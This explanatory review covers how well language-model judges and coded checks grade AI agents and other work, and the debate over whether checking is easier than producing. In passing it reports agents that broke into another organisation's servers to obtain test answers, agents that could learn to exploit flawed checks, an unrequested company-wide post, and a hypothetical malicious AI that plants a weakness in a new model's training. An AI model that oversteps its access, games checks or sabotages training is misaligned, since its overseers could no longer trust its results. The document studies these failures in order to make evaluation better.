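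Three open models judged each item eight times, and an item went into the hard set if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. This left 528 hard items and 683 easier ones, with another 162 set aside for development. Some judges could open files and screenshots as they chose, while others received the whole record in one prompt.

| Judge | How it read the record | Successes passed (hard) | Failures rejected (hard) | Balanced accuracy (hard) | Balanced accuracy (easier) |
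|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | all at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | all at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

GPT-5.5's 80.9% is the best result on the hard set, but it doesn't measure how well the model judges long tasks in general, because the set contains only items that other models often got wrong. Any items with wrong labels would tend to end up there too. The hard recordings are only slightly longer than the easier ones (medians of 122 and 118 steps), so length does not explain the difference.

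Combining the two sets changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 with tools has a balanced accuracy of about 87%, while Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, has about 88.5% when it reads everything at once. But on the hard set, Qwen wrongly passed 38.5% of the failures and GPT-5.5 only 10%, so Qwen would be a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants to avoid false passes.

GPT-5.5 did better with tools and Qwen did worse. The comparison also changed the screenshot size and how the software managed the record, so it does not show which change mattered.

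Judges were especially poor at identifying side effects. In one recording, someone completed a project-management task but also posted an unrequested update to a company-wide channel. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 correctly identified 24.1% of the failures caused by side effects, the highest share for any judge using tools. To be counted as correct, a judge also had to name the right type of failure, so GPT-5.5 may have rejected many of the other 75.9% but called the problem a misunderstanding.

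Judges can also be too strict about details. Opus 4.7 marked a run as failed on the grounds that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder, but the reviewers had accepted the run.

All the AgentHorizon recordings show people who completed a coherent task. Real agents also crash, repeat themselves and give up, and the benchmark does not test whether judges recognise those failures.

### Progress, and whether success was possible

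An agent that completes eight of nine stages gets the same outcome score as one that fails at the start. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had people label each step of an agent's work. The benchmark's 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the same questions as the annotators.

| Question about each step | Kappa between people | Macro-F1 for people | Macro-F1 for the judge |
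|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it aim at? | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.970 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 0.847 | 0.916 | 0.619 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 0.941 | 0.747 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 0.976 | 0.943 |

The high kappas measure agreement between two people, not between the judge and people. On macro-F1, the judge came close to people at telling whether a step completed a subgoal, but fell far behind at telling whether the subgoal was possible. A completed subgoal usually leaves a visible result, such as a saved file, but confirming that a menu has no suitable option may require looking through parts of it that the agent never opened.

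People rated the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. The judge's figure was 9.7% with reasoning switched off, so reasoning moved it further from the human figure. A judge that wrongly rates a subgoal as possible will penalise an agent for stopping at an obstacle, even if stopping and reporting the problem was right.

The judge's final verdict on whether a subgoal was completed matched the human labels for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer. Small error rates add up over a long task. Tasks had an average of 9.2 subgoals, so if mistakes were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in about 57% of tasks and the reviewer in about 66%. Mistakes probably cluster in harder tasks, which would make both figures higher.

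Wang and colleagues use this judge to rank agents, including one based on the same model as the judge. The judge placed that agent below four others, which they take as reassurance that it does not favour its own model. But the judge could still be overrating the agent if it deserved to rank even lower.

### Checking with code

A programmatic check avoids some of these problems by using code to inspect the result directly. For example, an agent might have to put two numbers in neighbouring cells of a spreadsheet. If it types both into one cell, the result may look almost the same in a screenshot, but code can open the file and read the cells.

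*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge and programmatic checks with human graders on 120 completed tasks, using the same criteria for each task. The checks reached the same overall verdict as people on 113 tasks, and the judge did so on 95. On individual criteria, the checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. The judge chose which screenshots to read, and it did worst where important evidence was off the screen, such as earlier output in a terminal.

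These checks were good partly because the researchers had repaired them. AI agents wrote the code for the checks, and the first versions agreed with people only 85.2% of the time, which is much closer to the judge's 79.2%. To find the errors, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks with a model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and in 76 of them the check was wrong. The automatic repair process fixed 68 of those. A model judge can therefore help find errors in coded checks even if it grades less accurately than they do.

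The comparison also leaves out tasks better suited to a model judge. The researchers excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because code could not reliably check every criterion. For example, code can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect the right two boxes.

Generated checks can be less accurate than OpenComputer's. For *ScaleCUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write thousands of tasks and the code to check them. An expert reviewed ten runs from each application domain, and the checks matched the expert's labels in 82.5% of cases. In a separate test, 94.5% of the checks ran without failing, so a check that runs properly may still produce the wrong result.

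Lv and colleagues used these checks to train agents, and one model's success rate on a standard desktop benchmark rose from 41.8% to 68.7%. Imperfect checks can evidently be useful for training. But an agent may learn to exploit the checks' mistakes, and its average score on another benchmark would not necessarily reveal this.

Even a correct check covers only what its author thought to test. Code that confirms a project update exists will pass a run that also sent the update to the whole company, unless someone wrote a check for unwanted messages. An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another organisation's servers to get the answers to a test. A check of the answers alone would have passed those agents.

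Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. Suppose an agent adds discount codes to an online shop, and the tests confirm that each discount is the right amount. The agent's code could pass every test even if it repeats the same forty lines in six files, and the maintainers might reject it for that reason. A model judge could look for such repetition, but agreement with the tests would not show whether its verdicts were right. Its verdicts would have to be compared with the maintainers' decisions to accept or reject the code.

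## Whether judging is easier than producing

Coded tests work because someone has made an agent's result easy to check. Many people expect model judges to have a similar advantage on every task, because judging work usually seems easier than producing it. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. If the same were true of all work, a model could reliably judge answers it could not have written, including those of a more capable model.

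Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, defended the view that judging is easier than producing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe, while people evaluated the results with help from models. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, holds a similar view. John Wentworth, a critic of this view, believes the question explains most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI. Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if solutions are generally easy to check, people can delegate almost any problem.

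### Four premises

The argument depends on four premises:

1. A solution can carry evidence that it is correct.
2. Checking this evidence costs less than finding the solution.
3. The judge can see the evidence and understand it.
4. The judge does not make the same mistakes as the producer.

The table applies them to four kinds of work.

| Work | Does it carry evidence? | Is checking cheaper? | Can the judge see and understand the evidence? | Do the judge's mistakes differ from the producer's? |
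|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | yes, the completed grid | yes | yes | yes, if the judge is a simple program |
| Written proof | yes, except for skipped steps | usually | only with enough expertise | not always |
| Story | for some qualities | yes, for those qualities | partly | often not |
| Business plan | very little | no, because the real test is to run the business | only the forecasts | often not |

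To check a completed sudoku, a program only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. But solving the puzzle may require trying many digits that turn out to be wrong.

A written proof should contain all the evidence for its conclusion, but authors skip steps they think are obvious, and if a skipped step is wrong, readers may miss the error too. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

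A careful reader can find some of a story's faults in the text alone. If a character dies in chapter two and is alive again in chapter five, the reader can point to both passages. But the text alone is not enough to tell whether the plot is original or whether readers will enjoy it. A model judge may also rate highly the same polished clichés that the model that wrote the story favours.

A business plan that assumes a café will have 200 customers a day contains almost no evidence for that number, which is the most important one in the plan. A judge can check the arithmetic in minutes, but nobody will know how many customers come until the café opens. If one model writes the plan and another judges it, both may have learned the same optimistic figures from the same articles.

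### The analogy with P versus NP

People often support the argument with an analogy to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. One example is whether a sudoku of any size has a solution, since a completed grid proves that it does. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, then some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

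Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore goes too far in citing the distinction to claim that many problems are provably harder to solve than to check. Even a proof would reveal little about model judges, because it would concern how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with their size, not how accurately a language model checks a particular answer.

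Wentworth's more basic objection, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, is that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy shows at most that checking is easier than solving for such problems. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that just prints "hello" is enough, but no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

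One reply to Wentworth's post is that the programmer in this example supplied no evidence that the program stops. If the programmer has to attach a proof, the judge can check it and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

Another commenter's example shows that attached evidence can make checking much easier. Anyone can multiply two large primes to get a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone who receives only that number has to factor it to confirm this, which takes far more work than multiplying. If the primes come with it, one multiplication and two quick primality tests are enough.

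Christiano replies that a judge does not have to decide every case. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall can reject a pile of 6.0000001 inches and ask for a taller one. Similarly, a client who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back. This policy rejects some good work in order to accept less bad work, and it is useful when the producer can make something clearly good. It would not help with the café, because rewriting the plan cannot provide evidence about future customers.

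### Finding flaws and ruling them out

Leike also draws on everyday experience. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Even so, separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper.

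Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement is a kappa of about 0.39. Each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees could also agree without picking the best science, and Leike claims only that reviewing is easier than writing a paper that gets into the conference.

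Wentworth argues that reviewing seems easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Christiano responds that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem, and that a security hole may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Leike makes the same point in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in a large program, but a second model can suggest possible bugs for them to check.

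Another commenter on Wentworth's post describes a limit of this method. Confirming and fixing the flaws that a model reports does not show that none remain. A working attack can be a short and convincing proof that line 212 has a security hole, but showing that the code has no security holes requires an argument that covers every possible attack. A judge that looks for flaws can therefore give strong evidence for rejecting a piece of work, but usually gives weaker evidence for accepting it.

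The problem is worse if the producer is trying to deceive the judge. Leike accepts this and gives the example of a malicious AI system that plants a weakness in a new model by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it in the code. If the code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

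Christiano and Wentworth disagree about how often a flaw stays hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. Christiano looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once told where to look. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples, so having seen few is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggests looking in areas where the truth eventually comes out, as it does when someone uses a disputed security hole to break into the system. This would settle many arguments about software but help less with research proposals or business plans.

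### Doing the hard work in advance

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei accepts that whether checking is easier than solving depends on the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

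Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem, and with enough test cases, a computer can check a program without anyone reading the code. This fits the earlier evidence that judges who cannot answer a question grade answers to it badly until they have an expert's answer. An expert still has to produce that answer, but it can then be used to mark thousands of others.

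Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is most suitable if:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check closely tracks quality
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

Wei's evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks are less likely to become popular, so popular benchmarks are weak evidence of how AI performs on tasks that are hard to verify.

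The law also depends on which property the check measures. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though a layperson can quickly see whether it works. The layperson can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

### A machine-checked proof

The clearest example supporting the argument is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, after months of work with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

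Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors on the day of the release. One independently written checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The next day, the maintainers of Lean's mathematics library certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

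All four premises hold in this case. The code contains every step of the argument, and checking the steps took far less time than finding them. A checker applies only the rules of Lean's logic, so it needs no knowledge of number theory. The communities also used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, so a bug in one would probably not appear in the others.

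A checker confirms that the code proves a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, all the points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly 1/2. Suppose the formal version mistakenly covered only points with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function is never zero there, so the statement would be trivially true, and a short proof of it would pass every checker but have no bearing on the hypothesis.

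People had dealt with this risk before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory vetted it. After the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

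The Lean checkers are ordinary programs, so their success does not show that a model judge would do as well. They also do not explain the proof, so people who want to know what new ideas it contains will have to work them out themselves. Most of the properties in the earlier sections, such as whether a message of condolence is comforting, have no formal statement that Lean could check.

A second proof posted the same day shows what model judges can do with ordinary mathematical writing. It was a 940-page draft on the same hypothesis, written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mathematicians can check each reported problem, but if the models had found none, the draft would still have needed expert review, because a model may overlook a gap in an argument that long.

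### Measuring the gap

In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers turn the argument into a quantity they can measure, the generation-verification gap. A model produces many answers to a question, a judge selects some of them, and the gap is how much better the selected answers are on average:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that produces the answers and g is the judge. J is the average quality of a set of answers, such as the share that are correct. The judge gives each answer a score, û_g, and w converts it into a weight, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. So f[w(û_g)] stands for the answers left after the judge's selection. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible.

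Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a programming problem and 200 of them are correct. Two judges each pass 90% of the correct attempts, but one also passes 20% of the wrong attempts and the other passes only 2%.

| | Judge with 20% false passes | Judge with 2% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts passed | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Wrong attempts passed | 160 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
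| Share of passed attempts that are correct | 53% | 92% |
| Gap | 33 points | 72 points |
| Relative gap | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The first judge gives the right verdict on 82% of all answers, but nearly half of the answers it passes are wrong. When most answers are wrong, the judge's false-pass rate matters more than the share of correct answers it passes.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it will pass 162 of the remaining correct attempts and 32 of the wrong ones, so 84% of the final selection will be correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it will pass everything it receives, and the correct share will stay at 53%.

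A positive gap also doesn't show that a judge is reliable. If 20% of attempts are correct, a judge that passes 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones raises the share of correct answers only to 22%. And selection cannot help on a question where every attempt is wrong.

### What the measurements show

Song and colleagues measured the gap in language models from 2024 or earlier that had not been trained to follow instructions. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. With some methods of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

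The researchers also used 288 four-by-four sudokus. Qwen2 72B, the largest of four related models, solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its own attempts raised this by 17 percentage points. Qwen2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing from selecting, because it could not check the grids, even though a few lines of code could have checked every one perfectly.

The gap shrank when the judge stayed the same and a more capable model produced the answers. The researchers explain that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect, which is a problem for supervising a strong model with a weaker one. Training a model on its own selected answers stopped helping after two or three rounds, and its answers became less varied.

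The same model made fairly different mistakes when asked for a verdict in different ways. For Qwen2 72B, the best single method had a gap of 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three methods raised the gap to 3.7 points.

When the Qwen2 models selected among their own answers to trivia questions, by contrast, the gap was below one point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or does not, so checking adds little.

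Davidson and colleagues found that judging facts was clearly easier for models than producing them. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise correct statements of the facts before they could produce the facts. They also remained better at recognising the facts than at producing them when the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts.

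A similar difference appears in larger models. When asked for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the advantage of judging, because a random yes or no is right half the time while a random guess at a score is almost never right. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve either ability.

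The two studies probably disagree because they gave the judge different kinds of mistakes to find. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied a correct answer and an altered one. A model's own mistakes are answers it already found plausible, so they should be harder for it to reject.

When a fact changes, a model's judgements also update more slowly than its answers. Davidson and colleagues trained models on new answers to some of the invented questions. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked to check it. Such a judge could accept both the old count of Saturn's known moons, 146, and the new one, 274.

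A judge from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. On questions about stock-market closing prices, models from OpenAI and Google were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were both wrong on the same question more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated.

### Models that produce better than they judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models can produce work they do not understand. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. The models and people wrote a response in one version of each task and picked the correct response from a list in the other. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse at picking.

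The models did especially badly when the errors in the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the other summaries were about something else, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they contained subtle errors, while people's accuracy stayed high.

*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. A model that can answer a question may therefore still misgrade answers to it.

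West and colleagues claim that models are worse at picking answers than people who can write equally well. That is narrower than the claim that models are worse at judging than at producing, which these results do not show. The scores for picking and writing are hard to compare because the difficulty of picking depends on the wrong options. Crowdworkers decided whether the written responses were acceptable, and they may have missed some mistakes because GPT-4 writes fluently. The models tested are also old, and the best model judges of 2026 are far better at recognising correct answers.

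*TasteVal*, a benchmark from October 2026, is a newer example from AI research. Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight machine learning problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code so that the test would not measure programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

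The main measure compares how much computing time a model and the best expert attempt need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

Models look much weaker at judging research proposals. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance in the TASTE study by Baig and colleagues, but it roughly matched the expert baseline on four of the *TasteVal* problems, with a multiplier of 1.12.

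The two tests set different tasks, so they do not show that models are worse at judging experiments than at designing them. A model in *TasteVal* can run an experiment and see whether the score improves, so it can recover from a bad idea. A model judging proposals has to choose without seeing any results, and it is graded on whether it agrees with people. *TasteVal* also gives every model a fixed problem, so it does not test whether a model can identify problems worth working on.

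*TasteVal* measured how much the feedback helps by hiding the scoring method on four problems. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Still, Wei's account would predict a fall, since the model could no longer check its work quickly and accurately.

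In a further test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments, a task closer to judging a proposal. A simple baseline was to guess that the score would be the same as last time. The best models closed about half the gap between that baseline's accuracy and the highest accuracy possible given random variation in the results.

Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it often could not tell a real improvement from luck.

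## How to divide the work between judges and people

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a month, and the pharmacy wants to know how many contain unsafe advice. Its pharmacists have time to read a few hundred, while a model judge can read all of them. The pharmacy has to decide what the pharmacists and the judge should each assess, and how to combine their results.

### What people can supply

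People can contribute in four ways, and the right people differ for each.

| What people supply | Who should supply it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and rubrics | experts, with whoever is responsible for the chatbot | leaving out a serious drug interaction counts as unsafe |
| Reference labels | people qualified to recognise the property | pharmacists label 200 replies as safe or unsafe |
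| Decisions on disputed cases | experts who have not seen the judge's verdict | a senior pharmacist rules on a reply about an unusual dose |
| Reports of their own reactions | the people who received the replies | customers report whether they felt patronised |

Customers should not label the safety of advice, because they may like advice that a pharmacist would reject. Pharmacists are also poor judges of how customers feel about the advice. In the study of empathic communication, experts' ratings barely matched what the people seeking support had felt.

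For some properties, the pharmacy needs members of a particular group to judge the replies. Patients who take methadone may notice that a reply about it is demeaning when other customers do not. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that a single annotator, often from an underrepresented group, may be the only one to recognise offensive content. A majority vote would discard that annotator's label.

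### The Alternative Annotator Test

If the pharmacy wants a judge to take over routine labelling, it needs evidence that the judge is a good enough substitute for a pharmacist. The test that Calderon and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. **Collect labels.** At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the judge labels them too. Here the people are three pharmacists, Ana, Ben and Chloe.
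2. **Leave one person out.** Start with Ana.
3. **Compare each item.** Check whether the judge's label or Ana's matches more of the remaining labels. If Ben, Chloe and the judge all chose "unsafe" and Ana chose "safe", the judge represents the others better on that item.
4. **Compare all items.** Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
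5. **Allow for cost.** Subtract an allowance from Ana's share, because human labels cost more. A statistical test then checks whether the judge's share is reliably above the result.
6. **Repeat for everyone.** Leave out Ben, then Chloe, and adjust for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge does better than Ana on 13 of 100 replies, Ana does better on 18, and they tie on 69. The judge then does at least as well as Ana on 82% of replies, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 87%. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting an allowance from the human's figure, of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers. If Ana is an expert, the judge has to beat 67%, and it clearly does. If she is a crowdworker, it has to beat 77%, and a lead of 5 points on 100 replies could be chance.

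The same performance is therefore enough to replace an expert but not a crowdworker. This makes financial sense, but experts often label the items where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept that researchers may choose a different allowance for such reasons. In their experiments, nearly every model passed with allowances above 30 points and failed with allowances below 5.

One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting, but the results varied by property. When judging pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features and struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. When judging emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine properties.

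A judge can also pass because one label is very common. In one dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed because it gave the top score about as often, although its scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

The test cannot detect an error that all the annotators share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a judge gets the best possible score by always predicting the majority label. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all overlook a newly discovered drug interaction, a judge that flags it scores lower than one that misses it too. To find such errors, the pharmacy needs evidence from outside the panel, such as replies containing planted mistakes.

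Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so researchers should report how well the annotators agreed with one another. If only one trusted expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge matches the expert better than a group of non-experts does.

Omar and colleagues designed their later version of the test for cases where different people label different items. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were usually enough for the test. One dataset, made up of pictures, had independently known correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

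That is good evidence for the test where people are mostly right, as they were on those pictures. The test is less informative where people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement between people (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A pass can also hide disagreement with a minority. On the DICES safety conversations, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but three failed when tested against Latinx raters alone.

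### Correcting for known errors

Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags 12% of the 10,000 replies as unsafe. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some unsafe replies. The pharmacy can correct the total if it knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe replies it flags) and specificity (the share of safe replies it passes).

The flagged replies consist of the unsafe ones it caught and the safe ones it flagged by mistake:

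flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

To check this, if 933 of 10,000 replies (about 9.3%) are unsafe, the judge flags 747 of them. It also flags 453 of the 9,067 safe replies, for a total of 1,200 flags, or 12%.

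Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones.)

The pharmacy has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

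variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge has graded n replies, and people have labelled m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe ones. If the pharmacists label 100 of each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0% to 14.7%. Having the judge grade more replies would hardly narrow it.

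Most of this uncertainty comes from specificity, because most replies are safe, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. With 170 safe and 30 unsafe replies, the interval would shrink to 4.9% to 13.8%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first to find a good mix.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add to only 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. If they add to 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate, and its verdicts contain no information about how many replies are actually unsafe.

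The correction can also fail when the pharmacy reuses the two figures for another chatbot. Suppose a second chatbot gives unsafe advice in 15% of its replies, but more subtly, so the judge catches only half of those replies. The judge will flag 11.75% of that chatbot's replies. Correcting this with the old figures gives a rate of 9.0%, which makes the more dangerous chatbot look slightly safer than the first.

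Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two judges graded answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Using the judge's error rates on one model for both could reverse which model appeared better, with a confidence interval that ruled out the true direction. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before assuming they are the same. That check takes much of the labour that sharing the error rates was meant to save.

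### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels more directly. People label a random sample of the replies, and the judge grades both the sample and all the others. A later version of the method estimates the true rate as

true rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all other replies − judge's rate in sample)

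The number λ controls how much the judge's verdicts count, and it is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

Suppose the pharmacists find 8% of a random sample of 200 replies unsafe. The judge flags 10% of the same sample but 12% of the other replies, so the sample probably contained unusually few unsafe replies. With λ at 0.6, the estimate rises to 8% + 0.6 × (12% − 10%) = 9.2%.

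The next table compares the methods for the pharmacy's judge, assuming that the true rate is 9.3% and the pharmacists label 200 random replies.

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 12.0% | ±0.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 9.3% | ±4.0 points |
| Verdicts corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 9.3% | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.3% | ±3.0 points |

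The judge's verdicts alone give the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Correcting them for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than using the pharmacists' labels alone. Prediction-powered inference is the most precise of the unbiased methods. Without a judge, the pharmacists would have to label about 360 replies to match its precision. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered inference more efficient than the correction.

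If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is often the case when the graded model is the newest and strongest available.

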